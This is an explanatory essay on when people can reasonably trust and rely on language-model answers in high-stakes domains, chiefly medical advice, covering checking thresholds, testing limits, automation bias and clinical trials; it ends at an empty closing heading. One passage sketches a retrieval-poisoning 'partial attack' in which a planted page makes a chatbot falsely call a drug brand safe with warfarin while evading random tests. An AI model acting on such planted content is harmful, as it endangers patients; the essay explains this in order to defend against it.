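# Trusting language models with high-stakes decisions, and how partial attacks erode that trust

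## What does it mean to trust a language model's answer?

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. People ask chatbots about films and recipes, but also about medicines, contracts and savings, where acting on a wrong answer can do lasting damage. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers were studying trust in colleagues, institutions and autopilots long before chatbots existed. Most of the vocabulary for trust in language models comes from that work, and some of it doesn't suit language models well.

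A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes from them how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which engineers adjust during training, first so that the model predicts a huge body of text well, then so that its answers score highly with human raters or automatic checks. Both stages favour true sentences, which are common in the text and which raters tend to prefer, so answers on familiar subjects are usually correct. But no step in the basic procedure checks the finished sentence against the facts. An answer that says "take 400 mg" when the correct dose is 200 mg can read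 just as well as a correct one.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. The correct answer is that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and that she should talk to a doctor or pharmacist first.

Her *trust* is her willingness to depend on the chatbot when a wrong answer could hurt her. The chatbot's *trustworthiness* consists of the properties that would justify her trust, such as getting drug interactions right, and it has or lacks them whether or not anybody uses it. *Reliance* means acting on the answer, whether she takes the tablet or leaves it in the box. She might rely on the answer without much trust because it is two in the morning and the pharmacy is shut, or trust it fully but never act on it because her back stops hurting. She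 should want *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the chatbot's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong.

Researchers easily confuse trust with reliance. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites the same survey finding by KPMG and the University of Melbourne twice. In one place, 66% of employees "rely on" model output without verifying it, and in another, 66% "trust" it without checking. Skipping a check is a behaviour, and someone in a hurry can do it while still doubting the output.

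The definition of trust as a willingness goes back to management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor the other party. The paper distinguished this willingness from actually taking the risk. In its model, a person compares their level of trust with the level of risk they perceive, and takes the risk only if their trust is greater.

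Three perceived qualities contribute to that trust. *Ability* is competence in a particular domain, *benevolence* is wishing the other person well for reasons beyond profit, and *integrity* is keeping to principles that the other person accepts. A lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a well-meaning mentor who does not understand the company can still wreck a protégé's career. Mayer and colleagues also argued that predictability is not enough. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but they don't trust him enough to bring him any.

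Ability applies to the chatbot fairly easily. It is specific to a domain, so a good record at tidying up emails is little evidence that the chatbot will be right about the patient's warfarin. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply, because Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the rain. It seems more sensible to look for benevolence and integrity in the people behind the chatbot. Benevolence would then depend on whether the company wants its users to stay well, and integrity on whether it would let a drug maker pay for a favourable answer.

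Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted this work to machines. They treated trust as an attitude, which is further removed from action than a willingness is. They treated reliance as behaviour that trust guides but does not determine, since workload or lack of time can intervene. They were concerned with whether trust matches what a system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call a good match "calibration", but in work on language models the word more often means agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

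On their account, a correct overall level of trust is not enough. Trust should also have *resolution*, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and *specificity*, so that it attaches to particular functions and moments. This is hard to achieve with a chatbot. It may be right about combining warfarin with ibuprofen, which any reference book covers, and wrong about combining warfarin with an obscure herbal remedy, yet it gives both answers in the same calm tone. A patient who trusts both answers equally will trust the second too much or the first too little.

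Trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. The patient might trust a good chatbot to just the right degree because she likes its layout. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call such trust unwarranted, even though it will do her no harm. On their definition, trust is *warranted* only if trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's real capability could change the trust. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If somebody swapped in a weaker model behind the same screen and the patient's trust stayed the same, it was based on the layout rather than the model's capability.

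People may often trust a language model's answer even when it is wrong. In the experiments that Ryser and colleagues review, people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. References raised trust even when fabricated, until someone looked them up.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two kinds of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when a user understands how the system actually reaches its decisions and finds that this fits her idea of good reasoning. It is extrinsic when she relies on evidence of the system's behaviour, such as a track record, test results or an expert's opinion. The patient has no view on how an interaction checker ought to reason, so her trust can only be extrinsic. She is in effect trusting whoever did the testing, and her trust is warranted only if the test questions resemble the ones she will ask.

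They also insist on specifying what the trust is for, which they call the contract. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao et al., 2025) assesses truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy separately, and warns that a high overall score does not make a model trustworthy in every context. The patient's contract is narrow and demanding. She needs the truth about these two drugs, even when someone would profit from her hearing something else.

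### Trusting a model or only relying on it

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting a machine. They usually start from Baier (1986), who held in *Trust and Antitrust* that trusting people means relying on their good will, while mere reliance can rest on their habits, their fears or their interest in profit. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they were relying on his routine and not on his good will towards them.

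Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applied the distinction between trust and reliance to artificial intelligence, arguing against a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust AI. He accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he considers this a form of reliance, because the system has no feelings towards its users and nobody can hold it responsible, so it cannot betray them. He also worries that calling the system trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

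One reply is that users do not experience a chatbot as they would a clock. Jacovi and colleagues reject the word "reliance" because people attribute intentions to these systems and feel betrayed when the systems fail. This is plausible as psychology, but Ryan could accept it and still call the trust misplaced. *Folie à 1*, a paper on delusions that chatbots induce, goes further than Ryan. It argues that users who think they trust a model are trusting only themselves, and that the model's agent-like manner hides this. Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, takes the opposite approach and defines a kind of betrayal by a system's effect on people's ability to correct their beliefs, without appealing to mental states or moral intent.

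The test may also be stricter than its source. As *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out, Baier wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and later philosophers mostly dropped the second half. Much of what a patient feels after a bad answer is probably the feeling of being let down. She can't say that anyone betrayed her, but a company offered her a service that failed her.

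In *AI and Trust*, Schneier distinguishes two kinds of trust. Someone who needs a package carried across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. Trust in the friend rests on morals and reputation, while trust in the post office, which he calls social trust, rests mainly on laws and technologies that make the service dependable. He considers it a category error to confuse the two, and would legally require the company that controls an AI system to act in the best interest of the system's users.

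This distinction makes very little difference to the decision about the tablet, because the patient needs evidence that the answer is right whichever word she prefers. Trust in the broad sense, meaning a willingness to depend on a system, doesn't require the system to have good will, though Ryan would call it something else. The distinction matters once an answer has done harm, because it directs attention to people with motives, namely the model's developers and anyone who tampers with it, rather than to the model, which may have none.

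### From films to medicines

If the same woman had asked for a film recommendation, a bad suggestion would waste her evening, and she would find out it was bad by watching the film. A wrong answer about the two drugs could lead to a bleed that puts her in hospital. A use is *high-stakes* when acting on a wrong answer can cause serious or irreversible loss.

The feedback changes with the size of the loss. Mayer and colleagues expected people to revise their trust in someone based on how things turned out. That works when the advice is about films. But many people who take ibuprofen with warfarin once will come to no harm, so a patient who follows the false answer will probably feel fine and trust the chatbot more. The patient may not find out that the answer was false until they are injured.

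Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25, and 11% reported deliberately varying their trust with the situation. The researchers recruited through their own university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so the percentage is weak evidence about users in general. One participant trusted answers completely where a mistake would not matter, and 70 to 80% where the answer had to be correct. The model does not become less accurate because the question is important. In Mayer and colleagues' account, people take a risk when their trust outweighs it, so the participant's trust could stay the same and they would still be more cautious when the risk is higher. How much trust a user should need before relying on an answer also depends on how much effort it takes to check.

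Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust is not at issue when users risk nothing, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

### Errors nobody chose and errors somebody did

One way the patient can get a false answer is through a *hallucination*, a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact with no attacker involved. The chatbot might tell her that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin because its training text contains many sentences saying that one common medicine is safe with another, and it produced a sentence that follows the same pattern. Ryser and colleagues list the usual causes as flawed training data, training goals that differ from what users expect, and limits in how the software selects its words. They also cite theoretical work showing that no model can be correct on every possible input,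 though that work doesn't establish how rare errors can become.

*Manipulation* is a deliberate change to what a model says, made by someone who gains from it. Suppose a chatbot's operator takes money from a supplement maker and instructs the model to recommend the supplement in every answer about health. This manipulation is crude, and a user would notice it after a few questions.

A *partial attack* changes only some answers, or only part of an answer, and leaves the rest sound. Suppose the seller of one brand of ibuprofen uses one of several possible methods, planting a doctored page among the documents the chatbot consults. The chatbot still gives the proper warning when asked about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. But when a question names the brand, it gives the right dose and sensible advice about food and alcohol, then falsely says that this product is safe with blood thinners such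 as warfarin. The false claim is easier to believe because the rest of the answer is accurate.

If the patient takes the tablet, it will affect her the same way whether the error was accidental or deliberate, but the difference matters for what other people can infer and do. Baier mentions shops where someone has poisoned food on the shelves "with intent". Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and can still rely on the shop, but they no longer trust it as they did. A better refrigerator will fix the fault that spoils milk, but a poisoner chooses which tin to poison and can choose another once the shop starts checking the first shelf.

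Testing a chatbot on a random sample of questions can show roughly how often it goes wrong, but can easily miss an attack on a single answer. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about 10,000 pairs of drugs, and an examiner checks 1,000 of them at random. If it hallucinates on 1% of the pairs, the examiner should find about ten errors, enough for a fair estimate of the error rate. If it is otherwise perfect but an attacker has changed the answer for one pair, the examiner has a 90% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who knows which pairs are on the test can choose one that isn't, and the examiner will then certainly miss the change.

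## When is it reasonable to act on an answer without checking it?

Whether to check an answer depends on the probability *p* that the answer is wrong, the loss *L* from acting on a wrong answer, the cost *c* of a check, and the share *d* of errors that the check catches.

Someone who acts without checking expects to lose *p* × *L*. Someone who checks pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Skipping the check is therefore cheaper when

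*p* × *d* × *L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c* / (*d* × *L*).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold, the error rate below which checking is not worthwhile. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. He weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an accident times the injury it would cause.

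Suppose a chatbot suggests a film. A bad film would waste an evening that the viewer values at $10. Reading reviews would take $3 worth of her time and steer her away from half of the bad films. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a bad suggestion exceeds 3 / (0.5 × 10), or 60%. Below that threshold, she can reasonably act on the suggestion without checking it, even if the chatbot is wrong more often than it is right.

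Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a case to cite in court. Looking the case up costs $20 of her time and catches every false citation, while filing a false one costs $10,000 in penalties and lost business. Checking is therefore worthwhile if more than 0.2% of the chatbot's citations are false (20 / 10,000). If 1% are false, each unchecked citation loses her $100 on average, five times the cost of looking it up.

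An answer below the threshold is not necessarily safe. If the lawyer's check caught only a tenth of false citations, her threshold would rise to 2%. At an error rate of 1%, she would then be right to skip the check, but only because it is nearly useless, and she would still expect to lose $100 per citation. She would need a better check, or she should find the case herself. The formula also averages losses over many occasions. That is reasonable for a law firm with thousands of citations, but a patient who might bleed to death can fairly ask for a wider margin.

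The person who has to check an answer may not be the one who suffers the loss if it is wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that a perfectly rational worker can check less than their employer would want, because the worker weighs only their own effort and losses. If a junior lawyer would bear $1,000 of the $10,000 loss, her personal threshold is 2%, ten times the one her firm and its client would want her to use.

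Checks can also be more or less thorough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, when a missed error wastes ten hours. If the model's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, a worker who knows that rate keeps looking until the chance that an undiscovered error remains falls to 0.85%, because another minute of looking would then be expected to save less than a minute. A better model therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the model is good enough not to check at all. Making checks faster does reduce the errors that get through.

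### How much testing a threshold demands

The lawyer has to estimate the true error rate, *p*, from answers that somebody has already checked. The chance of finding no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* checked answers contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to doctors in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when surgeons were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications.

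To show that the chatbot's error rate is below 0.2%, the lawyer therefore needs about 1,500 faultless answers. A hundred would only rule out error rates above 3%. At $20 a check, the full test costs $30,000, and if a single error turns up, she needs about 2,400 answers instead. Even a good model, with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of answering all 1,500 questions correctly.

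A large firm might recover the cost of testing a model, but an individual user can't and has to rely on other people's tests, which may cover an older version.

Some tasks meet the standard. Lijo had a small commercial model write 140 short financial briefs from company filings, and an automatic audit found no errors in any of them. That puts the error rate below about 2.1% if the briefs are independent, which is doubtful because they drew on only 20 sets of filings. With the costs Lijo set, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so a reviewer could have skipped it.

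### What an average accuracy score hides

Even a run of 1,500 correct answers only bounds the chatbot's average error rate. If 1% of the lawyer's questions concern obscure points of law, and the chatbot gets 10% of those wrong and everything else right, its overall error rate is 0.1%. That is well under her threshold, but its error rate on the obscure points is fifty times that threshold.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can have excellent overall accuracy and still consistently miss a rare but aggressive cancer. Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), small language models were right in only 0.7% to 4.6% of ultra-rare disease cases, while a system that looked up matching diseases was right in about 24%. The small models' average was higher because they did much better on better-known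 diseases.

Dangerous errors can also cluster on the same questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology, and a radiologist marked which wrong options could lead to real harm. Answering from memory, the models chose a harmful option 12% of the time on average, but on the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models did.

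Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the same mistake can reach everyone who asks the question, whereas a doctor's misconception affects only that doctor's patients. Asking a different model is a limited check because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random picking. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers can overstate how much independent checking a group of models offers. In the formula, a second chatbot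 therefore has a lower *d* than its accuracy suggests.

Test questions may also differ from the ones people ask. The woman who takes warfarin may forget to mention it, whereas an exam question would list all her medicines. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap between test scores and performance in use to testers' unstated assumptions, such as that a question arrives complete and in a single message. Results also depend on what is measured. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where a model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, though follow-up found that no patient was harmed.

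These problems would matter less if wrong answers looked different from right ones, because users could then check only the suspicious ones. Wind and colleagues asked each model the same question repeatedly and scored the consistency of its answers, where 100 means the same answer every time. Correct answers averaged 94.9 and dangerous wrong answers 87.8. The difference is real, but it would be hard to use to judge a single answer.

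### The human alternative

It would be unfair to hold a model to a standard that no professional meets. Suppose a paralegal charges $50 to find a case and gets it wrong 1% of the time, and each wrong citation costs the lawyer $10,000. Using the paralegal's citation unchecked costs the lawyer $50 plus an expected loss of $100, or $150 in total. Using the citation of a chatbot that costs almost nothing, also unchecked, is the better choice if the chatbot's error rate is below 1.5%.

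This threshold is different from the 0.2% error rate for skipping the check. A chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time is more accurate than the paralegal, but both still need checking. Arguments about whether a model is "good enough" often go wrong because one person means better than the alternative and the other means safe to use unchecked.

An unchecked answer should be compared with the help that is actually available. The woman with the sore back can't ask a pharmacist at two in the morning, but she can wait until the pharmacy opens before taking the tablet. Waiting would mean a bad night, but it would avoid the risk of a bleed.

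In some experiments, language models have done better than professionals. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but once again doctors using it did not clearly beat the AI alone. Written cases leave out examining the patient and noticing what nobody has mentioned, so these results don't show that a model could replace a doctor.

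Checking can also spoil a correct answer, which the formula ignores. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but also overturns 5% of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer removes 2.5 errors and adds 4.75, so the error rate rises from 5% to 7.25%. This risk is small when the check is looking up whether a court case exists, and much larger when it is asking a tired doctor whether a diagnosis feels right.

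The ranking can also reverse. Lijo recounts an experiment with management consultants on a task that researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone were right 84.5% of the time, while those who had GPT-4 and some instruction in using it finished faster but were right only 60%.

### Why checking often fails

Those consultants were free to check what GPT-4 told them. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It lowers *d*, often without the user noticing.

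*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians had sound recommendations for every case, while the other half had recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

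The trial had no group working without a model, so some of the gap may come from the lack of good advice on three cases rather than from bad advice. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking Fast, Slow, and Artificial* included that comparison in three experiments with 1,372 people solving reasoning puzzles. Participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people who had no AI when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

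PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the third experiment, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to only 42%. If the lawyer's checks caught 20% of false citations, an error rate of 5% would fall only to 4%.

Specialists working in their own field seem to do better, but not well enough to make checking reliable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw a model's answer with its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model disagreed with a physician's correct first answer, the physician kept that answer only 65% of the time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped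 a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. This is much lower than the 35% of correct answers dropped in the dermatology study, partly because it counts every assessment, including those where the AI was right.

People may also believe they have checked an answer when they haven't. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some of them checked the chatbot's answer by asking it again.

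A follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined three other models' ratings. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone. However, the researchers had again planted the errors, and other models are probably better at spotting a planted error than one they would have made themselves. Models often make the same mistakes, so the light may stay green for errors that weren't planted.

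### The assumption about where errors fall

All of these calculations assume that nobody chooses which answers are wrong. The lawyer can judge her next citation by 1,500 test answers only if errors are equally common in the answers she didn't test. Multiplying an average error rate by an average loss gives the right expected loss only if errors are no more common where the loss is large. Ordinary errors can violate both conditions, as with the rare diseases, and an attacker can violate them deliberately by changing an untested answer on which users have a lot to lose.

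## What does medicine require of a model's answers?

A pharmacist who advises a patient taking warfarin has passed exams, worked under supervision and learned when to send someone to a doctor. She can show which reference book her advice came from, and she can lose her licence if that advice is reckless. Clinicians, patients and regulators want similar things from a language model. They want trials with its intended users and for its intended purpose, and evidence that it refers the right cases to a doctor. They also want to be able to check the basis for its advice and to hold a person or company responsible for harm.

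### Why exam scores don't settle the matter

Language models have been able to pass medical licensing exams for several years. To find out whether this ability helps the public, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being ill. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used their usual methods at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

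Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

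Participants and models both left out important information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message lacked important details, and across the whole study the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct, and participants had to choose among them. The conditions they finally listed were correct only 39% of the time. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

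Scores on exam questions did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 licensing-style questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Tests in which a second language model played the patient were not much better predictors. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

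*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a complete exam question the "preformulation gap", and points out that doctors close it by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

The participants in the British study weren't ill, and the models dated from 2024. Today's models are far more capable, but a more capable model still needs to be told about the warfarin. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that models can get the missing information by asking for it. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of an agent built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user steer the conversation, as most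 consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average.

The agent listed the right diagnosis among its top five more often than clinicians who read the same transcripts, though the clinicians could not ask their own questions. Breda and colleagues counted a diagnosis as right if it matched what participants said a health professional had told them, and only 1,228 participants reported such a diagnosis. They also scored the agent's list rather than what people did after reading it, so the study does not show whether users would still pick the wrong suggestion.

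Most research has measured less than medicine requires. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 studies found in a January 2025 search. Of these, 58% measured accuracy, two studies measured privacy protection, and none measured security. The studies therefore provide almost no evidence on whether a medical answer stays correct when somebody tampers with the model's training data or the documents it reads.

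### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

If a chatbot tells a woman who takes warfarin that ibuprofen is safe with it, it has given harmful advice. If she asks only how much ibuprofen to take for a sore back, and the chatbot gives the correct dose without asking what other medicines she takes, the answer can also harm her, even though every sentence in it is true. The omission is harder for her to notice than a false statement because she would have to know what was missing.

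The most dangerous omission is probably failing to send someone to hospital. Doctors call sorting patients by urgency triage, and under-triage means assigning a patient less urgent care than they need. OpenAI launched the consumer product ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms.

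ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that it recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood) and emerging respiratory failure. In one case, according to Digital Health Insights, it described the danger to the patient's breathing but still recommended waiting. In borderline cases, reassurance from family or friends strongly shifted its recommendation, usually towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

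The 52% figure is less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it rests on four cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. Of the model's 64 answers to those cases, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers for the new study did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. The original test also made the model choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions.

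Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models in several formats. Under-triage was 17% with the original prompt. When they rewrote the cases in a patient's words, it was 21% if the models had to answer with a single letter and 50% if the models could answer freely. The free answers that counted as failures typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. This advice was scored as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours".

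So the 52% is not a usable estimate of how often a health chatbot fails in an emergency. The reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, though, because the researchers could not test the product in their region. They also found some support for the worry about reassurance. When they ran all 16 versions of one asthma case and one ketoacidosis case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16 of 32 runs. Claude's answers varied most when the case included something that played down the symptoms.

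About 60% of the freely written answers gave conditional advice, such as "go in if your reading is above 250." Doctors give such advice too, and it is sensible if the patient owns a meter, takes the reading and comes back with the result. Bean and colleagues' participants often failed at simpler steps than these. Neither test let the conversation continue, so neither measured how often the patient would have gone to the right place for care.

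A chatbot could avoid under-triage entirely by sending everyone to hospital, but that would fill emergency departments with people who have minor problems such as sore backs. ChatGPT Health also misjudged 35% of the non-urgent cases. A useful test has to count errors in both directions and weight them by the harm they do.

### Models in the hands of clinicians

There is now evidence from real care on tools that advise clinicians. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reads the notes a clinician types during a visit and flags possible mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients without a doctor present.

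*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits, some with an AI decision-support tool and some without. Independent physicians who reviewed the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, took part in the study.

A randomised trial then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences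 between clinicians and clinics, the estimate instead favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The officers with AI Consult did write better notes, and reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Better decisions may eventually lead to better health, and the trial may have been too small or too short to detect it. Treatment rarely failed in either group, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial was also too small to rule out rare serious harm, although reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool.

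An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. It considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their decision was justified only 28% of the time. Since most of the advice was sound, many of the unjustified decisions were probably failures to act on it. The officers seem to have erred at least as much by relying too little on the tool as by relying too much on it, although over-reliance, or automation bias, is the better-known problem.

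Other systems talk to the patient before the doctor does. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded reviewers rated its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

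A physician watched all 100 conversations, ready to stop one if the patient was at risk, and never had to. The true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, by the same calculation that applied to the lawyer's citations. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies beforehand, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study therefore supports using AMIE to prepare for a visit that is already planned, but it didn't test whether AMIE could tell a patient that no visit is needed.

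### People who would otherwise get late advice or none

The comparison so far has mostly been with a doctor or a search engine, but many people can't see a doctor soon, or at all. Agweyu and colleagues cite 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Poor care is also a problem. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system.

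In the Kenyan trial, the model cost about $0.04 per patient, less than the $0.15 per patient clinics saved on antibiotics. A tool this cheap would be worth having even if it helped only occasionally. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with leading her to an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She said that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home. One story can't establish an average benefit, but a trial that counts treatment failures over 14 days could easily miss this kind of benefit.

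The benefit and the risk might both be larger in places with worse care than Penda's, which already audits its clinicians regularly. A clinical officer can reject an unsafe alert, but a patient with a phone and no clinic has nobody to do so. Safety results from supervised clinics therefore don't show that unsupervised use is safe, even though unsupervised patients have the most to gain.

People who will eventually see a doctor have good reason to use chatbots for lower-stakes tasks. The American Academy of Family Physicians accepts in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots can help translate medical jargon, summarise test results and prepare questions for a visit. If the chatbot gets something wrong, the doctor has a chance to correct it before the patient acts.

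### What regulators ask for, and who answers for harm

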